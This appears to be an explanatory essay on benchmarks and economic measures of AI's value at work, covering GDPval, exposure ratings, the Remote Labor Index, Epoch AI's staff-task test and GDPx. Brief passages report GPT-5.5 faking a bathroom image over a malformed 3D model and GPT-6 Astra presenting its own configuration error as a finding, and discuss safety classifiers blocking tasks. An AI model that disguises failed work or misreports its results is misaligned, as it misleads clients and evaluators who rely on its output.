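*Intelligence per Watt* (November 2025) applied GDP weights to ordinary chatbot questions and exam-style problems. An AI model sorted each question into one of 22 occupational categories, which the researchers matched to government figures for GDP by industry. GPT-OSS-120B "covered" $20.3 trillion, or 69.6% of US GDP, on a set of real chatbot conversations, while a larger model covered only 23.3% on a set of reasoning problems.

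These figures don't show how much of the economy AI could run. In the chatbot conversations, an answer counted as accurate if an AI judge rated it at least as good as another model's, so answers weren't compared with a professional's work. Nearly half of those conversations concerned arts, design and media, while the reasoning problems were mostly about science, mathematics and computing. The categories also match industries only loosely, because office staff and managers work in every industry. The researchers describe the mapping as approximate and the results as upper bounds.

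Both studies use GDP weights, but only Zeinali and colleagues apply them to complete pieces of professional work. Weighting can correct how much each part of a test counts, but it can't make chatbot questions representative of the work people do.

### Results since 2025

When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored about 12%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

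A score of 84.9% means that the professional's work was clearly better in only about 15% of comparisons. If "most economically valuable work" meant most of these tasks, GPT-5.5 would have comfortably met the definition. But the tasks cover only part of each job, and an employer would also care how serious the failures are. The win-or-tie rate counts all losses equally. Experts who rated GPT-5's losing work in 2025 usually found it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They judged about 29% of it bad or worse, including roughly 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

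Checking the work also reduces the gain. OpenAI calculated the expected time for an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's own time

On the public tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the expert, but the whole process, including review and rework, was only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% in the same formula and the other numbers unchanged, the process would be about 2.3 times faster. Even with a model that never failed, it would be less than four times faster unless people checked the work more quickly or stopped checking it.

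Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a separate ranking called GDPval-AA. It uses the public tasks, but it compares models with one another and has an AI model judge the comparisons. The results are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a contest between them:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

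A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change them.

For this reason, GDPval-AA can't show whether AI outperforms professionals. Three models rated 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400 would have the same ratings whether human experts always beat all three or always lost to them, because the experts' work isn't included in the comparisons. Artificial Analysis could change this by including it. For now, the ranking helps people choose between models, and a new record means that a model has beaten other models.

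Critics also point out that OpenAI designed the tasks before capable agents existed. A single request with a fixed set of files suited the models of 2025, which did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Such a test may miss what newer agents can do over a long project, or the mistakes they make when nobody has prepared the files. Scores around 85% also leave little room to measure improvement.

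OpenAI responds to the last point by saying that the benchmark has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the professionals' work with something better and keep comparing models against it. That would make the test harder, but it would also change what the test measures, since a model could do worse than the new baseline and still outperform the original professionals.

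## Counting the share of wages exposed to AI

*GDPval* covers only 44 occupations, partly because it is expensive to have experts write and grade the tasks. Economists who want a figure for the whole economy usually estimate exposure instead, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. They split each occupation into tasks, rate what AI could do for each task, and add up the ratings, weighted by employment or wages. This is another weighted count, but it uses raters' judgements instead of benchmark results.

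### How raters turn tasks into a percentage

Most current measures build on *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI and two other institutions. The researchers asked whether a language model would let a worker finish each of 19,265 O*NET tasks in half the time or less without loss of quality. A task was rated E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take extra software built on the model, and E0 if neither would help enough. People and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately.

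The lowest estimate of an occupation's exposure, α, includes only E1 tasks. The highest, ζ, weights E1 and E2 tasks equally. The researchers mostly used β, which gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to build the software. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones.

Take a made-up insurance claims clerk with five tasks.

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating | Contribution to β |
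|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to claimants | Core | 25% | E1 | 25% |
| Check claims against policy records | Core | 25% | E2 | 12.5% |
| Interview claimants in person | Core | 25% | E0 | 0% |
| Summarise files for managers | Supplemental | 12.5% | E1 | 12.5% |
| Inspect damaged property | Supplemental | 12.5% | E0 | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | | 50% |

The clerk's β is 50%, while α is 37.5% and ζ is 62.5%. Suppose an insurer employs 100 of these clerks at $60,000 each and 100 cleaners at $30,000 each, and the cleaners' β is 5%. The company's exposure is 27.5% when weighted by headcount but 35% when weighted by wages, because the clerks earn two-thirds of total wages. Weighting by wages probably raises the figure for the US economy too, since Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed.

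The wage version assumes that a clerk's pay divides among tasks in proportion to their weights. But nobody pays clerks separately for letters and interviews, and the weights don't measure hours. If a clerk spent four days a week interviewing claimants, 50% of their pay would still count as exposed.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of US tasks, and that additional software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. On the β measure, 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

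These figures depend on a lot of guesswork. The annotators knew language models well but mostly hadn't done the jobs, and they often didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. People and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, since each gave that rating to only about 15% of tasks. The correlation between their E1 ratings was only 0.22. They agreed better on β, and better still on whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

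The ratings are also old. They describe models available in early 2023 and the software that people then expected to build on them, yet researchers still use them in 2026.

### The Iceberg Index

In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) measured exposure in wages. They catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and used language models to match the tools to the skills that 923 occupations require. A skill counted as automatable if language models could use an existing tool to perform the relevant tasks. They weighted each skill by its importance to an occupation and by that occupation's pay and employment.

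Counting only computing and technology jobs put the exposed share of US wages at 2.2%, or about $211 billion. Extending the method to administrative, financial and professional work raised it to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. The index leaves out robots.

The 11.7% is an estimate of the wages attached to skills for which AI tools exist. It doesn't mean that AI could replace 11.7% of workers or that employers could save $1.2 trillion. Chopra and colleagues give the example of financial analysts, whose jobs they expect to survive even if AI can process many of their documents. The researchers also didn't test how well the tools work. They call the estimate conservative because it includes only tools already in production, but also an upper bound because it assumes that a skill AI shows in one occupation carries over to others.

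To check the index, the researchers sorted states into three groups by exposure, then again by actual use of Anthropic's Claude. The two sortings put 69% of states in the same group, about twice what chance would produce. The check covered only the technology part of the index, so it provides little evidence about the office and financial work that accounts for most of the 11.7%.

A different definition of exposure gives a very different total. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimated that tasks exposed to either language models or robots take up about 80% of US working time. That figure includes tasks that robots can do only in limited settings, regardless of price. Robots were cheaper than people for 0.3% of job tasks, and Anthropic estimated that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling at their past rate.

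### From ratings to actual use

Looking at what people already do with AI can reduce the guesswork. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) introduced "observed exposure", which combines ratings of what language models could do with records of how people use them. The measure gives more weight to use at work and to cases where the AI does the task rather than helping a person do it. Observed exposure was only a fraction of the feasible exposure estimated from the ratings.

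The latest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, from June 2026, adds workers' own estimates. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users and asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. That question is closer to the "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's Charter than a question about saving time would be. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure but lower than the theoretical ratings. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

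About 30% of these respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Respondents with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share of tasks AI could do to be about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year did. The more experienced respondents may know more about what the job involves, or they may do harder work under the same job title.

Using AI for a task also doesn't show that the AI did it well. In the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) added measures of task success, complexity and autonomy, which it produced by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. These measures are more informative than conversation counts, but a transcript rarely shows whether a client accepted the report or a court accepted the brief.

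For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers instead of using chat records. They showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did regularly and which they used AI for. The older exposure ratings explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score used. Clerical workers used AI less than their ratings predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used AI at all.

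The survey results also raise doubts about measures based on chat records. Bick and colleagues compared their own figures with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and every pairwise correlation among the four sources was below 0.4. Part of the problem is that a chat usually doesn't reveal the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper may both be counted under that activity, so their work can be matched to the wrong occupation's wages.

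### From exposed tasks to extra output

Exposure scores don't measure how much money AI saves. To estimate the effect of exposed tasks on economic output, economists often use a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, when one part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total output from the same resources rises by roughly that part's share of costs times the proportion saved.

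Suppose a bakery spends 10% of its budget on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The bakery can now make the same bread for 2% less. Hulten showed that similar arithmetic works for a whole economy if markets are competitive and the change is small. The cost share limits the gain, so even software that made bookkeeping free would save the bakery only 10%.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The calculation multiplies four numbers.

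| Step | Figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US tasks exposed to AI, weighted by wages | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of the cost of the work | 53.5% | 0.66% |

The first figure comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The second comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would be cheaper than people for tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for visual work. The third is the average of a 40% time saving in a writing experiment and a 14% productivity gain among customer service agents, both early results with language models. The last step is needed because AI in this calculation saves labour but not the offices and equipment the work also uses.

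The product is a 0.66% rise over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%, arguing that the early experiments used tasks unusually easy for AI to learn and that many later tasks would be harder.

The four numbers are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The first three look dated. The cost study assumed that firms would have to build specialised vision systems, whereas a general language model can do many tasks with little customisation. The labour savings come from studies of language models from 2022 or earlier, before AI agents could work on a project for hours.

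The same formula gives a much bigger number with different inputs. Suppose firms adopted AI for all of the 47% of tasks that human raters marked E1 or E2, and that it halved the labour cost of each. If we treat the share of tasks as a share of wages and leave the last figure unchanged, the gain would be about 12.6%, or 19 times Acemoglu's estimate. Full adoption within ten years is a very strong assumption, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows that Acemoglu's small result comes mainly from the inputs and not from Hulten's theorem.

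In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's framework using their own reading of the evidence. Their estimates of the annual gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's original estimate.

The theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable if AI transforms a large part of the economy. Cost shares change as some work gets cheaper, and the tasks AI can't do may limit total output. The calculation includes cheaper ways of doing existing tasks but omits new products and faster scientific discovery. Acemoglu acknowledged that discoveries could matter but doubted they would have large effects within ten years.

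Newer work relies less on a single number. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, based on a 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, also treats jobs as bundles of tasks but lets users choose how capable AI becomes and how widely firms adopt it. Its scenarios for 2030 range from business as usual to growth faster than any in history, with a middle scenario of about twice the normal growth rate.

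Official statistics can't yet settle the matter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no break in US productivity growth in its June update. This is evidence against a very large effect so far, but an extra 0.07 points a year would be too small to detect in the data, and even an extra 0.68 points could take years to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Exposure and later employment

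If exposure scores identify work that AI could take over, employment in exposed occupations might be expected to fall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to track employment after generative AI became widespread. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell 16% relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers remained stable.

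The Stanford lab later extended the data to April 2026. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the difference is much smaller, with employment growing by 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment was weaker in occupations where Claude users tended to delegate whole tasks, but it had no clear relationship with how often users worked alongside Claude. The original exposure ratings don't distinguish between these two kinds of use, so they probably leave out something important about which jobs are at risk.

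AI may not be the cause of all this. The Stanford lab cites a Danish study that found the same pattern by age but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. It also cites a study that attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Between 2022 and early 2025, the think tank EIG (2025) found, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Most such studies can't separate AI's effects from other economic changes, according to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*.

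Employment is also an imperfect test of the scores. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, people may buy more of it, and firms may keep as many lawyers even though AI does much of their former work. The scores could then accurately measure what AI can do without predicting job losses.

### Exposure as a measure of generality

Exposure is an attractive measure for defining AGI because it covers nearly every occupation, including work that would be hard to turn into a benchmark. It can also use the same wage-bill weights as the definitions discussed earlier. If only 5% of wages were exposed to a language model, it would be hard to call the model general in the Charter's sense.

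A high score is much weaker evidence, because AI can speed up a task without outperforming people at it. Suppose 80% of a 40-hour job is exposed and AI halves the time those tasks take. The exposed work falls from 32 hours to 16, so the whole job falls from 40 hours to 24. The worker saves 40% of the time and may still be needed for every task. An AGI definition that required only a score above one half would count the AI as passing on this job, even if it couldn't do any of the work alone.

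Even if AI could do four of a job's five tasks alone, the job might not be 80% automatable. Somebody may have to check the results, or the fifth task may require a person to be present all day. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Anthropic had reorganised its work around AI, and human attention had become the bottleneck.

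People seem to stay especially involved when they use AI for well-paid work, which counts most under wage weights. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third. Claude produced more in the conversations about best-paid work, but users also contributed more.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five sources to rank occupations by their relative exposure to AI. The bureau warns that the categories do not estimate worker replacement, and that all five sources treat the parts of an occupation as independent, ignoring bottlenecks. The theoretical sources among the five also assume AI no better than that of mid-2023.

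Exposure ratings have a serious limitation as a basis for defining AGI. They usually describe what a class of technology could do for an occupation, so they can't show whether one model is more general than another. A new model would get the same scores raters gave in 2023 unless someone rated the tasks again, and even the new ratings would be predictions until the model had attempted the work.

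## Scoring AI by the paid work it completes

Exposure ratings predict what AI could do for a worker. A more direct method is to give an AI a job that somebody has already paid a person to do and, if the result is good enough, count the fee as the AI's earnings. No client pays the AI, but because the fee covers a finished piece of work, nobody has to guess how a salary divides among tasks.

An early example was SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025. According to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, the test consists of 1,488 software jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature and were worth $1 million in total. The AI had to write working code for some jobs and, for others, act as a manager and choose the best of several freelancers' proposals.

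OpenAI tested two of its own models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude did best, earning a little over $400,000. On the public part of the benchmark, it earned $208,050 out of $500,800, or 41.5%, according to The Decoder. The models failed most of the tasks, and eWeek noted that they were better at fixing bugs than at understanding what caused them.

*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) followed with more than 1,100 programming tasks that software could grade. But it used estimated prices rather than fees somebody had actually paid, which are the method's main attraction.

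### How the Remote Labor Index works

Programming suits AI unusually well, so these results were weak evidence about other freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI run the benchmark.

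The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The fees total $143,991.

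One brief requires five short animations of a new set of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. Another requires three designs for an apartment's bathroom, six furniture layouts for the apartment, and lighting and electrical plans.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators don't penalise the AI for minor flaws that the professional's work also has. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

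Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every project that evaluators had passed, and two researchers judged a random sample of 50 again and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed.

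When choosing the 240 projects, Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team, as well as work whose results take time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Excluding these categories is sensible in a test meant to track progress, but the automation rate probably understates how much freelance work AI can do as a result.

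### From 2.5% to 16.1%

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, Manus did best of the six AI agents tested, completing six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' work and missing parts in 35.7%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in one set of architectural images the house looked different from each angle. The few successes were mostly logos, advertisements, audio editing, reports and simple data visualisations.

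By July 2026 the best rate had risen to 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Decoder's article adds that this figure, for Claude Fable 5, covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could judge the other 22. If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which matches 38 out of 240, so the researchers may have run the missing projects since. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of projects and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

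Some of the increase may have come from a better setup. In 2025 the agents typically had an hour for each project, but in the July tests they had up to 24 hours and a computer with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also criticised each draft, and the first kept revising until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the organisers extended the time limit and added software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. More time and software therefore can't explain most of the rise. The critic's contribution is harder to separate from that of the newer models.

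Fable 5 also had a larger budget, capped at $150 per project instead of the other two models' $50. The Center for AI Safety set the caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5 needed a higher cap because it costs more to run, so the three models weren't compared at equal cost. An AI that spent the full $150 on every project and succeeded at 16.1% of them would cost about $930 per accepted project, more than the average professional's fee. In practice the cost could be lower, because most attempts cost less than the cap and a client could use AI only for the kinds of work it does well.

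The organisers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted the judge until its pass rate on older models' projects roughly matched that of the human evaluators, then used it to evaluate projects by two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it had built was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which AI agents still do badly.

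The AI judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order. This suggests that rankings from AI judges, such as GDPval-AA, are more reliable than absolute figures, such as the dollar values that Zeinali and colleagues calculated. The tasks in Zeinali and colleagues' study mostly produce documents, which are easier for an AI to inspect than 3D models, so an AI judge may make smaller errors on them.

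GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't appear to have published scores on the index yet. The best models of December 2026 can probably complete more than 16.1% of the projects.

### Counting projects or counting dollars

The automation rate gives every project the same weight. Mazeika and colleagues also report dollars earned, which weights each project by its fee. The two scores can rank systems in opposite orders. Take ten made-up projects:

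| Projects | Fee for each | Completed by system A | Completed by system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight logos | $100 | 6 | 0 |
| One website | $700 | 0 | 0 |
| One animated film | $2,500 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of projects | | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the $4,000 total | | 15% | 62.5% |

System A completes more projects, but system B earns more money. B's score would fall from 62.5% to zero if evaluators changed their minds about the film.

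A milder version of this happened in the 2025 results. Grok 4 completed five projects (2.1%) and GPT-5 completed four (1.7%), but GPT-5 earned $1,180 and Grok 4 earned $858. With so few projects, the reversal could easily be luck. The dollar scores were also lower than the completion rates overall. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

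Real fees are about as uneven as those in the example. The most expensive project in the index cost $22,500, or 15.6% of the total. About 228 projects have a recorded price, and half of those cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half is worth at most about $22,800. An AI that completed only the most expensive project would therefore earn about as much as one that completed the 114 cheapest. The dollar score is a much noisier measure of ability than the project count because it depends so heavily on a few verdicts. The project count has the opposite fault, since it gives a quick logo the same weight as a 450-hour project.

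Neither score accounts for the cost of running the AI. Mazeika and colleagues propose a third measure that does, "autoflation", the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if clients always choose the cheapest acceptable method. Suppose the set is one $200 project and one $800 project, and an AI can complete only the first, for $50. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%. This is the most useful of the three figures for estimating savings, but a few expensive projects can dominate it too.

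### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

*GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with professionals on kinds of digital work that people are paid to do. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on *GDPval* but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Freelancers sold past projects |
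| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text and office documents | Video, images, audio and 3D models |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a reasonable client |

The type of output is probably the most important difference. Brand and Burnham describe multimedia work as a general weakness of AI models. To finish an animation, an agent has to operate graphical software, watch the result, and find and fix any mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check their work this way. A legal memo, by contrast, is mostly text, which a language model can read back directly.

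The choice of tasks widened the gap between the two benchmarks' results. *GDPval* tasks are mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index left out writing categories because AI was already good at them. Including those categories would have raised the index's automation rate with no change in the models.

The evidence is mixed on whether task length explains where models fail. On *GDPval*, models did worse on longer tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success didn't fall on jobs that took professionals longer. Models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

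The number of parts in a project may matter more than the hours it takes. If a project has ten parts and an AI has an independent 85% chance of doing each one acceptably, all ten will be acceptable only about 20% of the time. The apartment brief has more than ten parts, and a client who receives good furniture layouts but an unusable electrical plan hasn't received what they paid for. But a grader comparing two reports can more easily forgive a weak paragraph.

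The Remote Labor Index, like *GDPval*, provides everything the AI needs, so vague instructions can't explain the gap. Because the tasks in both benchmarks are so self-contained, Brand and Burnham expect that even very high scores on either would mean that workers delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI could do whole jobs.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

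Epoch AI has tried to measure something closer to a whole job by testing models on its own staff's work. In the first round, from October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

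The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision, so it would have scored close to zero by the standard of the Remote Labor Index.

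The mistakes were often ones of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

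This is good evidence that models with excellent benchmark results can still be poor substitutes for a particular organisation's staff. But it covers few tasks at one small research group, whose staff set the standard for work that resembles their own. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. Like the absence of writing projects from the Remote Labor Index, this makes the score less useful for estimating how much of the job AI can do, although it better reflects the work that remains.

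### What a price measures

A dollar-weighted score depends entirely on prices, which Epoch's test doesn't use. The argument for using prices, as with wages, is that they show what buyers think the work is worth. Prices also reflect how much work a project takes. In the Remote Labor Index, the correlation between log price and log hours is 0.785, so hours account for roughly 60% of the variation in log price.

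But hours of human work are a poor guide to how difficult a project is for AI, since success didn't fall as hours rose. The rest of the variation in price comes partly from factors unrelated to the work itself. Skills that few freelancers have command higher fees, even if they are easy for an AI. A large company may pay more than a café for the same logo. Clients may also pay more for fast delivery. Suppose the animated film in the earlier example would normally have cost $1,000, but the client paid $2,500 to have it by Monday. At the normal price, system B's share of the money would be 40% instead of 62.5%, even though it made the same film.

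The freelancer's country could have an even larger effect on a dollar-weighted score. A designer who charges $10 an hour earns $200 for a 20-hour project, while one who charges $60 earns $1,200, so the second project would get six times the weight. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork for 2,341 hours of work, or about $10 an hour, which suggests that many of them live in countries where wages are well below American ones. The projects in the index paid better, at about $24 an hour, but *GDPval* values its tasks at about $45 an hour because it uses American wages. Combining the two benchmarks by dollar value would therefore give an hour of freelance work about half the weight of an hour of *GDPval* work.

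The recorded prices are also approximate. Freelancers reported them from memory or records, often in round numbers, and some are estimates of a fair price for redoing the work rather than amounts actually paid. Most of the projects with recorded dates are from the past five years, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation. Prices may change again as AI takes over more of this work.

Prices are still the better weights for estimating how much money clients could save, since a client in a hurry does save more. The project count is better for judging how general an AI system is, preferably with separate results for each kind of work. Weighting by hours would remove the effects of haste, wealth and country, but it would give extra credit for replacing slow freelancers, and 16% of the projects have no recorded time.

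## The case for testing only the most lucrative domains

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, would choose tasks by what customers are going to pay for AI rather than by what buyers have paid people in wages and freelance fees. When Kan and colleagues launched the GDPx benchmark in November 2026, they predicted that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue would come mostly from sectors that earn a high return on the strongest models, not from the economy as a whole. They argue that choosing domains by share of GDP or from the O*NET list is therefore a mistake for anyone tracking the progress of those models.

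The argument depends on the strongest models being expensive. Kan and colleagues say the price of Claude Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify using it for many tasks. Suppose insurers pay claims clerks $10 billion a year and chip companies pay designers $2 billion. If a cheap model handles claims as well as the best one, no insurer will pay extra for the best. But if only the best model can design a chip that saves its buyers $5 billion in electricity, its developer can charge for a good part of that saving. Claims work therefore counts five times as much as chip design if domains are weighted by wages, but not at all if they are weighted by the revenue the best model can earn. This resembles the theory of superstar markets, in which a small advantage in quality earns a much larger reward.

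Other benchmarks also concentrate on well-paid work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

### What GDPx tests

GDPx covers 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. According to Kan and colleagues, 14 specialist companies helped make its 206 tasks. Three work on chip design, two on materials science and one on each of the other domains. The designers wanted specialists because a task that today's best models fail may be badly written rather than hard.

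When GDPx launched, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Nearly every model tested at launch scored zero in law and finance, where GDPx by default gives no credit for work that is only partly right.

At launch, Opus 5.5 was best at quantitative trading, hardware and chip design, GPT-6 Astra at AI research and materials science, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at biology and software engineering. These domain scores are less certain than the overall scores because the average domain has only about 19 tasks, so one more success could raise a domain's score by about five percentage points.

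### How refusals change the ranking

Some developers add safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous-looking requests. On GDPx, these classifiers sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task counts as a failure. Kan and colleagues think this probably explains why Gemini 4 Carbon, whose classifiers seem weaker, came first in biology. They also found that Meta's Muse Wonder Full was the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin.

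Muse Wonder Full came fourth overall at launch with 9.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 8.5%. When Kan and colleagues left out the three affected domains, Meta's models fell well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI led both of their late-November leaderboards. The second left out the same three domains and also gave partial credit in law and finance, so refusals don't explain all the differences between the two.

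Kan and colleagues say that either leaderboard could be correct. If the aim is to predict revenue, refusals should count as failures, because a customer gets nothing from a refusal. A definition of AGI is about what a system can do, so it should leave refusals out or test the model without its safeguards. The difference can be large. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, but the version released to customers refuses to write working exploits, which is what ExploitBench tests.

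### Agents' Last Exam

Kan and colleagues criticise two broader benchmarks by name, *GDPval* and *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). *Agents' Last Exam* groups digital occupations from the O*NET list into 55 fields according to the software and methods people use. Sun, Han and colleagues say they did not choose industries by economic rank, so SemiAnalysis's complaint about GDP and O*NET applies only to their use of O*NET. By their classification, *GDPval* covers 16 of the 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14.

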